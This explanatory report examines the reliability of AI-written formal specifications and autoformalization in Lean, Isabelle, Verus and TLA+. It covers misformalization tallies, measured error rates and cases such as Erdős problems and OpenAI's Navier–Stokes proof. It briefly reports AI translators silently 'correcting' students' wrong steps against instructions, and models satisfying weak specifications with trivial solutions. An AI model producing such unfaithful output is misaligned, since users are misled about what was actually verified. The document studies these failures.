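# Can AI-written formal specifications be trusted? Evidence from autoformalization and AI-assisted proving

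## What a proof checker guarantees and how a formal statement can be wrong

A proof assistant is software for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a logical language and checking them by computer. Mathematicians use proof assistants to confirm theorems, and engineers use them to show that a program behaves as it should. Both begin with a formal specification, a statement in the logical language of what the theorem claims or what the program must do. The proof applies only to that statement, and people can get the statement wrong.

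For decades, the very few people with the expertise wrote specifications and proofs by hand. Kleppmann (2025) reports in *Prediction* that seL4, the core of an operating system, had 8,700 lines of C code, and that proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle. Language models now do much of this work. They write proofs, and they translate ordinary mathematical or technical language into formal statements, a task called autoformalization. Kleppmann therefore expects the hard part to shift from finding the proof to knowing whether the proved properties are the ones people cared about.

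### From an intention to a checked proof

A claim passes through several forms before a computer can check it:

intention → informal text → formal statement → proof → kernel check

Someone has a theorem or program in mind and describes it in ordinary language. A person or an AI system turns the description into a formal statement and then looks for a proof. Finally, the kernel, a small part of the proof assistant, checks every step of the proof.

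Most of the prominent AI-written proofs of 2026 were written in the proof assistant Lean. Lean users rarely spell out a proof in full. They call tactics, small programs that each build part of it. Every tactic produces a term, an explicit record of the logical steps, and the kernel checks the term however it was produced. This is why, according to Lean's reference manual, a bug in a tactic does not endanger the system as a whole. For the same reason, if a language model makes up an invalid step, the kernel rejects the result. Isabelle, an older system, is protected by a different design. As Paulson explains in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), the programming language itself can confine the rules of inference to the kernel, so that no other part of the program can create a theorem without using those rules.

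Kernels can have bugs. In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted an invalid, AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) reports that Lean's developers fixed the error in the week they learned of it. Lean now comes with four additional kernels (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). A user can run them all on one proof, and an invalid proof would then pass only if every kernel accepted it. But the kernels all check the proof against the same formal statement, so running more of them doesn't help if that statement is wrong.

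The strictest procedure in Lean's reference manual uses a tool named comparator. Someone trustworthy writes a file containing only the statement, and someone else, perhaps an AI system, submits a file with a proof. Comparator checks that the statements in the two files match exactly, including every definition they use, that the proof relies only on permitted axioms, and that every kernel in use accepts it. The manual lists what a user must still trust after these checks, including that the statement in the trusted file contains no human error.

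No improvement to the kernel would let it check that a formal statement matches what someone intended. The intention exists in somebody's head, or at best in prose, and a kernel can't compare a formula with something that isn't a formula. *Insertion Sort*, a textbook chapter on proving a sorting program correct, quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." For this reason, people usually distinguish verification, which shows that a proof or program satisfies its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification matches what people want. A formal statement is faithful if it means what the writer of the informal source intended, and a misformalization if it doesn't, whoever wrote it.

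The risk of a wrong formal statement depends on what the AI translates. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes two tasks that are both called autoformalization. In the first, a faithful statement already exists in Lean, and the AI only has to turn an informal proof into a formal one. A successful check then proves the theorem, but it doesn't show that the informal proof is correct, since the AI may have used a different argument. In the second, harder task, the AI translates a whole text, including its definitions and statements. A successful check can then be very weak evidence for the original result, because the AI may have changed the statement into one it could prove.

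### How a wrong statement behaves

Most mathematical statements in Lean use Mathlib, Lean's main library of human-reviewed definitions and theorems, which de Moura puts at 2.5 million lines. Some Lean and Mathlib conventions differ from those in textbooks, so a line that looks like a familiar theorem can mean something else.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a miniature example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog about Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers: no such a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Put into ordinary notation, Buzzard's Lean version is this:

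for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

The statement looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers start at 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the statement because it is well-formed, but no proof of it will ever compile.

This kind of error does limited harm when the theorem is known to be true, because someone whose proof keeps failing rechecks the formal statement and finds the zero. It does more harm in an open conjecture, where nobody can tell from failed attempts whether the statement is false or just hard to prove. If the formal statement is false, its negation is true, and in this case the negation takes about one line to prove. An AI system that proved it would have a valid proof, but the intended conjecture would still be open.

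A statement can also go wrong by becoming trivially true. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) deliberately builds one from Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The experiment's version states that for every even number n from 6 up, there are two odd primes p and q that satisfy (p + q) − n = 0, where the natural way to write the condition is p + q = n.

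The two are equivalent in school arithmetic but not in Lean, where subtracting one natural number from another must give a natural number. Lean's reference manual describes this subtraction as truncated at 0, so 6 − 20 is 0. The condition therefore holds whenever p + q is at most n, and the pair (3, 3) satisfies it for every even number from 6 up, which is the whole proof. Karazoupis submitted the proof to an online version of comparator, and it passed all six kernel checks.

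The formal statement is true, so accepting it was correct, but it isn't Goldbach's conjecture. Karazoupis tested 999,998 even numbers with exact arithmetic, and 3 + 3 gave the wrong sum for all of them except 6. The experiment shows that such a statement can pass every check, but not how often one arises by accident, because Karazoupis designed this one to mislead.

A software specification can fail in a subtler way, by leaving out a requirement. *Week 9*, a lesson from an online programming course in Lean, states that a correct sorting program must, for every input list, produce an output that is in non-decreasing order and contains the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. If a specification includes only the first condition, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and the kernel will accept the proof, which is easy because an empty list has no elements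 to be out of order.

Language models do give trivial answers when a specification is weak enough to allow them. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs and proofs that the programs met them. They inspected a random sample of the successful answers by hand, judged roughly 9% of the specifications too weak, and found models meeting weak specifications with trivial solutions. They don't treat this as cheating. The models solved the problem as written, which differed from the intended one.

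A specification that requires only that a sorting program's output be in order is incomplete, but it is true of every working sorting program. This makes the error harder to notice than one that leaves a specification false or trivially true. A false statement can't be proved, and a prover that tries its negation will often succeed suspiciously fast. The proof of a trivially true statement tends to reveal the problem, as Karazoupis's does by using the same two primes for every number. But when an ordinary, correct sorting program is verified against the incomplete specification, the program passes its tests, the proof takes real work, and the kernel accepts it. The gap matters only when a person or an AI system later supplies a different program that meets the specification but does something useless. To find the gap earlier, a reader has to work out what the specification fails to forbid,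 which is harder than spotting a wrong condition.

This problem gets worse as statements grow, because a formal statement includes every definition it uses. Xena gives two examples from research mathematics. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a central open problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines of definitions and supporting code on top of Mathlib. The second example is an AI-written Lean library containing the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of that library hold the definitions that determine what the theorem's statement means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the most exotic groups. In his view, by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that an AI system proved it.

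That argument is reasonable, but it catches one kind of error better than another. The theorem says that every finite simple group appears on a certain list. If a faulty definition had dropped a group from the list, the statement would be false and no proof could exist. But a definition that let too much onto the list would make the statement weaker than the real theorem. That statement could still be proved, so only reading the definitions can rule out this kind of error.

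### Where the errors come from

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) is the best available source on real misformalizations. It describes a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, including 1,642 open conjectures. Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere maintain the collection with outside contributors. They had corrected 291 misformalizations by the time of the paper, and they classify them by where the error entered. At the translation level, the informal text was accurate and explicit, but whoever formalized it made a mistake. At the underspecified level, the text was accurate but left something out. At the source level, the text did not express what its author intended.

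| Level | Type of error | What goes wrong | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Misrepresentation | The formal statement has a wrong quantifier or connective, or lacks a condition that the text gives | 140 |
| Translation | Semantic | The writer overlooks how Lean represents a type or an operation | 103 |
| Translation | Syntactic | Lean parses an expression differently from what the writer meant, for instance because of a misplaced bracket | 9 |
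| Underspecified | Implicit conventions | The text omits a condition that specialists take for granted | 23 |
| Source | Reporting | The statement changed as the literature repeated it, usually through typos | 15 |
| Source | Mathematical | The text contains a genuine mathematical error | 1 |

The Fermat and Goldbach examples are fairly realistic. The paper uses natural numbers that include 0 and subtraction that stops at 0 to illustrate semantic errors, which account for 103 of the cases. The sorting specification would count as a misrepresentation if the informal text had asked for the output to have the same elements as the input, and as underspecified if the text had said only "sort the list".

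Translation errors make up 252 of the 291 cases (87%), and a careful comparison of the formal statement with its source could in principle have exposed them. In the other 39, the source has the same error or omission as the formal statement, so a reviewer who compares the two line by line may find that they agree. Only someone who knows the subject would notice the problem.

One correction from the collection shows how small a semantic error can be. A contributor wanted to define what it means for all the coefficients of a polynomial f to be odd. The first line is the original condition and the second is the corrected one:

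```
∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)
∀ i ≤ f.natDegree, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

The symbol ∀ means "for all", and `f.coeff i` is the coefficient of xⁱ. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every natural number i, and the coefficients above the polynomial's degree are all 0. For example, x² + 3x + 1 has the coefficients 1, 3 and 1, followed by infinitely many zeros. Because 0 is even, no polynomial satisfied the original definition of having odd coefficients. The corrected definition requires only the coefficients up to the degree to be odd.

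The damage from a definition like this depends on the theorem that uses it. The definition makes "Some polynomial with odd coefficients has property P" false, but it makes "Every polynomial with odd coefficients has property P" vacuously true, because nothing can meet the statement's conditions. A prover could then prove the second statement without showing anything about polynomials.

None of these counts is an error rate for AI, because the published tally doesn't separate errors by who wrote the statement. People wrote the early statements in the collection by hand, most recent submissions involve AI tools, and human reviewers examine all of them. The tally also covers only the errors that somebody found. The maintainers regularly run automated provers on the collection, and a surprising proof or disproof often leads them to a misformalization. This method is good at exposing statements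 that are false or trivially true. It is less likely to expose plausible statements that differ from the intended ones, so the tally may well understate their share.

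## How often AI translation goes wrong in mathematics and software

Several studies have directly measured how often AI translation goes wrong, which the *Formal Conjectures* tally cannot show. An early one, *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, on 150 random problems from MATH, a collection of school competition problems. Codex translated them into Isabelle from a prompt with ten worked examples. Many of the problems are questions with a numerical answer, so the researchers added the known answer to make each one a statement that could be proved. They read all 150 translations and judged 38 (25.3%) perfect.

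The most common fault, found in 46 translations, was failing to match a mathematical concept with Isabelle's definition of it. For instance, the translations often failed to use Isabelle's function for a maximum to express "the greatest possible value". Assumptions were missing or inconsistent in 26 translations, and 20 had syntax or type errors. A missing assumption is more dangerous than a syntax error, because Isabelle rejects a statement with a syntax error before anyone can prove it by mistake, but can accept one with a missing assumption. The share of faithful translations was therefore probably higher than 25.3% among those that Isabelle would have accepted.

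Wu and colleagues also used imperfect translations to improve an AI prover. They had it attempt the translated statements, then trained it on the proofs it found. Its success rate on miniF2F, a set of competition problems that people had formalized, rose from 29.6% to 35.2%.

### AlphaProof's 80 million statements

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, took the same idea much further. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe how they built its translator and trained its prover:

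1. Experts translated about 2,500 problems into Lean by hand and wrote out their reasoning for about 50 of them. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro imitated that reasoning for the other translations. This gave about 7,000 training examples, on which the team fine-tuned a copy of the model.
2. The fine-tuned model translated problems for which an expert's Lean version already existed. A low-compute version of AlphaProof then tried to prove that the two versions were equivalent. Whenever it succeeded, the team added the translation to the training data, which grew to about 70,000 examples.
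3. The translator worked through about 1 million problems in ordinary language and produced about 80 million Lean statements, or roughly 80 per problem. For questions of the "find all n" kind, the team supplied plausible answers.
4. The prover attempted these statements, with a random instruction each time either to prove or to disprove. Lean checked the results, and the prover learned from every valid proof and disproof.

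The equivalence test in step 2 is a strict check of faithfulness, but it needs a trusted formal version to compare with. Nearly all of the million problems lacked one, so nobody knew which of the 80 million statements were faithful.

Mistranslations mattered little for training. If the translator had written Fermat's Last Theorem with zero allowed, as in Buzzard's example, the prover could have disproved the statement, and the disproof would have been correct reasoning in Lean. As Hubert and colleagues point out, any well-formed statement is a valid problem, whatever its relation to the source. The training signal depends only on whether the proof or disproof is correct. The prover often settled bad translations quickly, and the system did not retry statements it had disproved. Producing many translations of each problem also raised the chance that at least one was right.

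To measure the translator's accuracy before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, the team had a panel of about three Lean experts judge one translation for each of 50 representative olympiad problems. The panel found 60% correct overall, with 81.3% correct in algebra but only 33.3% in combinatorics. On 50 problems from the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, 64% of the translations were correct. The paper reports these as single-try rates, although each translation had already been filtered by majority voting, a syntax check, a consistency check and quick attempts to prove or disprove it.

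At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof proved three of the six problems and a separate geometry system solved a fourth, which together earned a silver-medal score. Experts formalized the five non-geometry problems by hand, without the translator, as soon as the organizers released them, though they failed to formalize one of the combinatorics problems within the first day. The team had consulted the two mathematicians who would judge the solutions, and the judges cared mainly about whether the system could solve a formally stated problem, not whether it could translate one under competition conditions. In a side experiment, the translator correctly formalized three of the five problems, the same three that AlphaProof proved.

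AlphaProof's success is weak evidence for trusting AI-written statements. It shows that a prover can learn a great deal from unchecked translations, but the team tested the prover on statements that people had written. The team found misformalizations among these too, in two public benchmarks, including statements whose conditions contradicted each other.

### Recent measurements in mathematics

More recent studies examine faithfulness directly. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) uses a standard theorem to show how small changes can lose a statement's meaning. The theorem is that a continuous function f on a nonempty compact set, such as a closed interval, attains its maximum, which means there is one point x in the set such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every point y in the set. If a translator swaps the order, the statement becomes "for every y there is an x such that f(y) ≤ f(x)",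 which is trivially true because x can be y itself. If the translator leaves out "nonempty", the statement is false. Lean accepts all three versions as well-formed.

In a pilot study, Mohammad and Sheikh had people label 400 randomly sampled translations of graduate-level analysis by an AI system, and found errors of meaning in 19%. They report a similar rate, 19.4%, for a separate set of 384 AI-written translations that two experts labelled independently. The two figures support each other, but the paper does not name the system used in the pilot, so it is hard to know which other systems the figures apply to.

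An average may also not show where the errors occur. LeanSide checks students' proofs by translating each step into Lean, so it has to translate wrong steps as accurately as right ones. Guo, Kothari and colleagues (*LeanSide*, 2026) tested it on 137 proofs that undergraduates wrote in sessions alongside a linear algebra course. Two researchers who knew the course judged the steps and referred disagreements to the instructor.

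| Student's step | Steps | Unfaithful translations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,038 | 18 | 2% |
| Incorrect | 117 | 22 | 19% |

Overall, 40 of 1,155 translations (3.5%) were unfaithful, but the rate was about eleven times as high for the incorrect steps, which are the steps a checker is meant to catch.

In 12 of the 22 unfaithful translations of incorrect steps, the translator silently corrected the student's mistake. For example, a student might forget to transpose a matrix and so multiply two matrices whose dimensions don't fit. That product can't be stated in Lean, so a faithful translation doesn't compile. LeanSide's translator uses the compiler's error messages to revise its output until it compiles, and the easiest way to do that here is to add the missing transpose. The translator made such corrections even though its instructions were to preserve the student's meaning,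 mistakes included. In other cases, it turned a student's vague statement into a stronger claim.

The same loop of compiling and revising is common in AI coding tools, so the risk is not limited to students. When anyone uses autoformalization to check an uncertain argument, the translator may correct the argument before it is checked. LeanSide translates each Lean statement back into ordinary language, which gives users a way to notice such changes. The students, none of whom could write a Lean proof, agreed with the experts on 83% of the unfaithful steps.

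Human review doesn't remove all the errors either. After releasing a fixed set of 100 reviewed statements, the *Formal Conjectures* maintainers audited it. They combined corrections already made in the collection with manual and AI-assisted checks. *Formal Conjectures* reports 14 unfaithful statements, and gives this as a lower bound:

- Seven had small changes of meaning that left a valid problem at least as hard as the intended one.
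- Four could not be proved as written.
- Three were weaker than intended, and at most two of those had a trivial proof.

The maintainers conclude that the errors barely affect the set's use as a test of AI provers. That is fair, since a prover could gain undeserved credit on only three problems. But the seven harmless-looking changes also matter to someone who wants to know whether a particular theorem holds, because a checked proof of any of the changed statements would prove something other than the intended claim.

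Like the tally of corrections, the 14% is not an error rate for AI. It may also understate the problem for research mathematics, because only 50 of the 100 statements are research results, while 43 are simple tests and supporting facts. Nearly all statements of these simple kinds in the wider collection already have proofs, which rules out errors that would make them unprovable, though not other errors.

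### Measurements in software

People can check a program's specification by running it on examples, which they usually can't do with a theorem. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of check to test how well AI agents write specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The agents wrote the specifications for Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs. Each specification has a precondition, which defines the valid inputs, and a postcondition, which defines the correct outputs for each input. The agents could run Verus and try their drafts on sample cases before submitting.

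Verus specifications are logical formulas that don't normally run, so the researchers extended Verus to compile them into executable checks. They then tested whether each specification accepted valid inputs and correct outputs and rejected invalid or incorrect ones. The test cases came from Codeforces and from "hacks", inputs that contestants had devised to break rivals' programs after those programs had passed the official tests. A specification passed only if it classified every case correctly.

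A small example from the paper shows what can go wrong. The task is to find the leftmost position of a number in a sorted list, or to return −1 if the number is absent. Counting from 0, the leftmost 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 is at position 1. The researchers show four faulty specifications:

- The precondition requires each number to be larger than the one before, so it rejects this valid list. A program verified against it has no guarantee for lists with repeats.
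- The precondition doesn't require the list to be sorted at all.
- The postcondition doesn't allow −1, so it rejects a correct answer when the number is absent.
- The postcondition accepts any position that holds a 20, so a program that returns 3 passes verification.

The best of the six agents, running Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 77.8% of the problems. Agents running other frontier models passed on 51.1–57.8%, and those running open-source models on 21.5–25.5%. Agents often failed to specify problems for which they could write correct programs. This can happen because a specification has to distinguish all acceptable answers from unacceptable ones, while a program only has to produce one acceptable answer for each input.

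The true rates of faithfulness may be lower, because a finite set of tests can miss errors. Agarwal and colleagues found that measured success fell steadily as they added tests and made them more varied, and that the hacks exposed failures the official tests had missed. Even so, the tests were stricter than a judge model (a language model that decides whether a specification is faithful), which missed 26% of the failures the tests caught.

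Results look much worse for TLA+, a language for describing systems in which many processes run at once. Amazon and Microsoft have used it to check the designs of large databases. Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, collected 205 TLA+ specifications and tested 30 models. They report that at most 8.6% of the output was semantically correct, meaning that it passed a model checker. A model checker is a program that explores every state a finite version of the system can reach.

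The 8.6% is the combined pass rate of 25 open-weight models, of very different quality, with the most successful of four styles of prompt. The researchers set aside some specifications for training and tuning and excluded a few that lacked necessary files, which left 26 test cases. Running every model on all 26 with that prompt produced 56 passes in 650 runs. The best model, a small version of DeepSeek R1, passed 14 of the 26. With the other three prompts, no open-weight model passed anything, but the researchers trace at least 97% of those failures to problems in their test environment, such as modules that the checker couldn't find, so those results are weak evidence about the models.

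The five proprietary models received only one prompt, which was among the less successful ones. GPT-5 did best of the five, with 26 specifications that parsed and 7 that passed. It seems unlikely that a small open model is really twice as good as GPT-5 at specifying systems. The difference in prompts is a more plausible explanation for its higher score. All 30 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the study is poor evidence of what the strongest models could do at the end of 2026.

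The same research group soon published a larger benchmark, *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026). The strongest model's specifications parsed 87% of the time but passed the model checker only 16% of the time. The pass rate rose to 26% when the researchers told the model which names the checker expected. No open model exceeded 1%. So even in better-controlled tests, models write valid TLA+ far more often than correct TLA+.

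### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The studies differ in too many ways for a comparison of these figures to show that AI is good at translating student algebra, fair at contest problems and very poor at distributed systems.

| Study | What was translated | Who or what judged it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 150 competition problems | Researchers | 25.3% perfect |
| Hubert and colleagues | 50 olympiad problems | About three Lean experts | 60% correct |
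| Mohammad and Sheikh | Graduate-level analysis | Human labellers | 19% unfaithful |
| Guo and colleagues | 1,155 steps of student proofs | Researchers and an instructor | 3.5% unfaithful |
| *Formal Conjectures* | 100 statements, after human review | Manual and AI-assisted audit | At least 14% unfaithful |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 581 programming problems | Executable tests | 21.5–77.8% passed |
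| Bisharat and colleagues, first TLA+ study | 26 system descriptions | Model checker | 8.6% of pooled runs passed |

One difference is the size of what is translated. LeanSide's rate is for single steps, often no longer than one equation, while a TLA+ specification describes an entire system. If each step had an independent 2% chance of being translated unfaithfully, about a third of 20-step proofs would contain at least one such error.

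The studies also define failure differently. The TLA+ studies, like Wu and colleagues, count output as a failure if it doesn't parse. Mohammad and Sheikh count errors of meaning in statements that Lean accepts. A system that often writes invalid code but rarely changes the meaning would do badly on the first measure, even though its mistakes would be easy to catch, and well on the second. The studies also tested different models, from Codex to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and some models had feedback from a compiler or sample tests while others had a single attempt.

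Grading rules alone can change a result by a large factor. For *TLA+-Bench*, Bisharat and colleagues graded one fixed set of model outputs under progressively stricter rules, using the same model checker throughout. Under the most lenient rule, 10.0% of the outputs counted as correct. The researchers then required that the system do something, since a system that never leaves its starting state can easily satisfy a safety property. They also required that the property being checked could fail, because a model writes its own definition of that property and may define it so weakly that it always holds. Removing these vacuous passes lowered the rate to 1.7%.

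## Cases in which a checked proof did not settle the intended claim

### Problems from Paul Erdős

Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand mathematical problems. In 2023, the mathematician Thomas Bloom launched a website that collects them, and it has become a popular testing ground for AI. A problem's meaning may have changed when Erdős wrote it down, when Bloom restated it, or when someone else translated it into Lean. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version.

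Problem 124 had one error in the Lean text and another in the wording. In 2025, Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle, an AI prover, on the Lean version in the *Formal Conjectures* collection, and Aristotle proved it. The Lean text contained an unintended extra hypothesis. An extra hypothesis normally weakens a theorem by limiting it to the cases that satisfy the hypothesis. But *Formal Conjectures* reports that Aristotle's proof never used this one, so the same argument works without it.

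The more serious error was in the wording of Problem 124, which Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe as flawed in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. The flaw was fairly easy to see because the solution followed trivially from published results. Even a perfect translation of that wording into Lean would have missed the intended problem.

A valid proof also doesn't show that a result is independent of earlier work. Feng and colleagues list Problem 728 as a new result that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro found autonomously. But Kevin Barreto, a co-author partly responsible for that result, stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human work. The argument appears to draw on work by the number theorist Carl Pomerance.

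Trying to state a problem in Lean sometimes exposes a gap in its wording. Problem 978 was originally to determine whether a polynomial f takes infinitely many values that are not divisible by the (k−2)th power of any prime. Several attempts to formalize it led to a revised problem with explicit conditions, including that there is no prime p for which p^(k−2) divides every value of f. If such a prime existed, the answer would trivially be "no".

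Feng and colleagues also measured how often valid proofs miss the intended problem. In December 2025, they ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, on the 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary language, so people judged them, not Lean. An AI verifier passed 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians set 12 aside as ambiguous and graded the other 200:

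- 137 were fundamentally flawed.
- 50 were valid but answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask.
- 13 were valid and answered the intended question.

If Aletheia had written all of these proofs in Lean, the kernel could have rejected the flawed ones, but it could not have distinguished the 13 from the 50.

Most of the 50 misreadings came from conventions that Bloom's site explains but that the team had not given to Aletheia, such as which of two meanings of "complete" applies. The problems were also still listed as open, so a misreading that made one easy was more likely to produce a valid proof than a correct reading was. For these two reasons, the results do not show that AI misreads four problems in five. The same selection effect is likely whenever someone runs a prover over a large set of open conjectures.

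In one case, Problem 75, Erdős himself made the error. The problem is to find an infinite graph (a network of vertices joined by edges) that meets two conditions. Coloring the graph so that joined vertices differ in color must take ℵ₁ colors, where ℵ₁ is the smallest uncountable infinity. Any n of its vertices, for large enough n, must also include a large set in which no two are joined. In a stronger version, that set must make up at least a fixed share of the n vertices.

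A different internal model at Google answered the stronger version. Its proof had an invalid step, which the mathematicians repaired by assuming the continuum hypothesis, a claim about infinite sets that can be neither proved nor refuted from the usual axioms. The proof uses a graph whose vertices are pairs (x, y) with x < y, taken from a very large ordered set, and each pair (x, y) is joined to every pair (y, z). If the elements of the ordered set are split at random into two groups, A and B, then no two pairs with x in A and y in B are joined, because their shared element would have to be in both groups. Each pair has a one in four chance of having x in A and y in B, so for any n pairs, some split gives at least n/4 of them with no edges between them.

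The argument is neat, but outside experts helped the team discover that Erdős had also wanted the graph to have only ℵ₁ vertices, and the model's graph has more. Bloom's site had accurately copied the problem from a 1995 paper in which Erdős left out this condition, so comparing a Lean version with the website, and then the website with that paper, would have revealed no discrepancy. Erdős had stated the condition in two other papers, and one of them, from 1982, already contained essentially the same proof.

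### Which Navier–Stokes problem OpenAI solved

In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof about whether the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", that is, predict infinite speed at some point. The equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for an answer to the question.

Charles Fefferman's official problem statement from 2000 has four alternatives, and OpenAI proved two of them, C and D. Alternative C allows an external force to act on the fluid, and OpenAI's proof relies on a carefully constructed force. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the Lean statement was already in that collection, and OpenAI changed only technical details such as imports and notation. The formal statement therefore followed the official wording, and OpenAI had not written it to suit the proof.

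Many experts, however, cared about a fluid with no external force. *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett) quotes the mathematician Luis Silvestre, who considers the Clay problem settled but the main problem still open. Diego Córdoba, who helped develop the approach that OpenAI's proof follows, defends the force, arguing that every known fluid is subject to one. But the force in OpenAI's proof is unlike anything in nature. Within two weeks of the announcement, three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method cannot work without it.

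I would not call this a misformalization.

Fefferman explicitly wrote the force into the problem, and the Lean statement includes it. The mismatch, which dates from 2000, is between the prize problem and the question most specialists had in mind.

### Why the written Navier–Stokes proof remains unchecked

OpenAI published a paper in ordinary mathematical language alongside the Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the two and found that they differ in ways unrelated to the external force.

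They first show with a small example how such differences arise. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave an OpenAI model a wrong proof, which factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The model instead used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the supplied proof is still wrong.

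In the Navier–Stokes paper, one difference concerns Lemma 8.6. The lemma is about solving an equation Nφ = F, where F is a known function on a two-dimensional surface and N takes a derivative in a fixed direction. It bounds the size of the solution, written N⁻¹F, in terms of the size of F:

- **Written proof:** ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- **Lean proof:** ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here ‖F‖ₘ is the largest size that F or any of its derivatives up to order m reaches, and C and K don't depend on F. The closest Lean theorem is weaker than the written lemma because it requires control of five extra derivatives of F instead of four.

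The Lean proof needs one more derivative than the written proof because it uses a different sum. Both proofs break F into waves with frequencies k. Solving the equation can enlarge a wave by a factor of about 1 + |k|, and each extra derivative of F offsets this by a factor of 1/(1 + |k|). Four extra derivatives leave the written proof with a sum of terms 1/(1 + |k|)³, which is finite in two dimensions. The Lean proof instead uses a sum of terms 1/(1 + |k|)⁴, which requires a fifth extra derivative. Both sums converge, so the discrepancy is no reason to think the written lemma is false.

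A second, deeper difference appears in a later step. The written proof and the Lean proof bound the same quantity by different expressions, using different mathematical tools, and neither bound can simply replace the other.

The theorem is still proved, because the kernel checked every step from the axioms to the final statement. If the weaker version of Lemma 8.6 had been too weak for a later step in Lean, that step would have failed. But the written proof takes different steps, and the Lean proof doesn't show that all of them hold. Someone who wants to use the four-derivative bound in other work has to check that bound on paper. Bastounis and colleagues don't say whether the written proof is correct.

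In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Jack McCarthy examined one of the books, in which Meta counted 56% of the target statements as formalized. He reported that he could not find a single accurate statement among them. Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful, but mainly with other AI systems. McCarthy examined only one book, so his finding is not an error rate for all 26.

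### Why ambiguity can be harder than the halting problem

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical text. They imagine a textbook that lists polynomials p₀, p₁, p₂, … with whole-number coefficients. For a particular e, the textbook defines nₑ as the smallest natural number n for which pₑ(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then defines rₑ = 1/(nₑ + 1) and states that (rₑ + 1)² = rₑ² + 2rₑ + 1.

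The identity is elementary, but it makes sense only if nₑ exists. If the equation has a solution for every n, nₑ doesn't exist, and according to the researchers, a faithful translator should refuse to translate the passage. Lean doesn't require nₑ to exist. Mathlib's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so nₑ becomes 0, rₑ becomes 1, and the proof compiles. This happens with the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, since x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 solve the equation for every n.

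Deciding whether nₑ exists is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops on a given input. No program can solve the halting problem in every case. The proof uses a classical theorem that, for any program, there is a polynomial whose equation has a solution for a given n exactly when the program stops on input n. For that polynomial, nₑ exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. Even a device that could tell whether the program stops on any single input could not always decide this, because there are infinitely many inputs. More complicated definitions of the same kind lead to even harder problems, with no upper limit on the difficulty.

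This worst-case result shows that no translator can always answer and be right about every member of a specially constructed family of definitions. It doesn't show how often such definitions appear in real papers, or how often a translator would get them wrong. Similarly, engineers can prove that particular programs stop even though the halting problem is undecidable. A translator can also decline to answer, or state the existence of nₑ as an assumption for a reader to assess. Bastounis and colleagues call the usual method of guessing and compiling "doomed to mistranslate". The theorem supports that for their constructed family, but only measurements can show how well the method works on ordinary mathematics.

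### When the Lean code proves a different result from the paper

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports on Xena that for about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, Paper 194 claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper rather than the conjecture, though Buzzard considers the corollary impressive.

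OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, so these 38 are not mistranslations. But a reader who sees Lean code next to a paper may wrongly assume that it proves the paper's main result. The count also doesn't show that the other 252 or so statements are faithful. When Buzzard wrote in November, nobody had checked them systematically, though he had no reason to expect failures.

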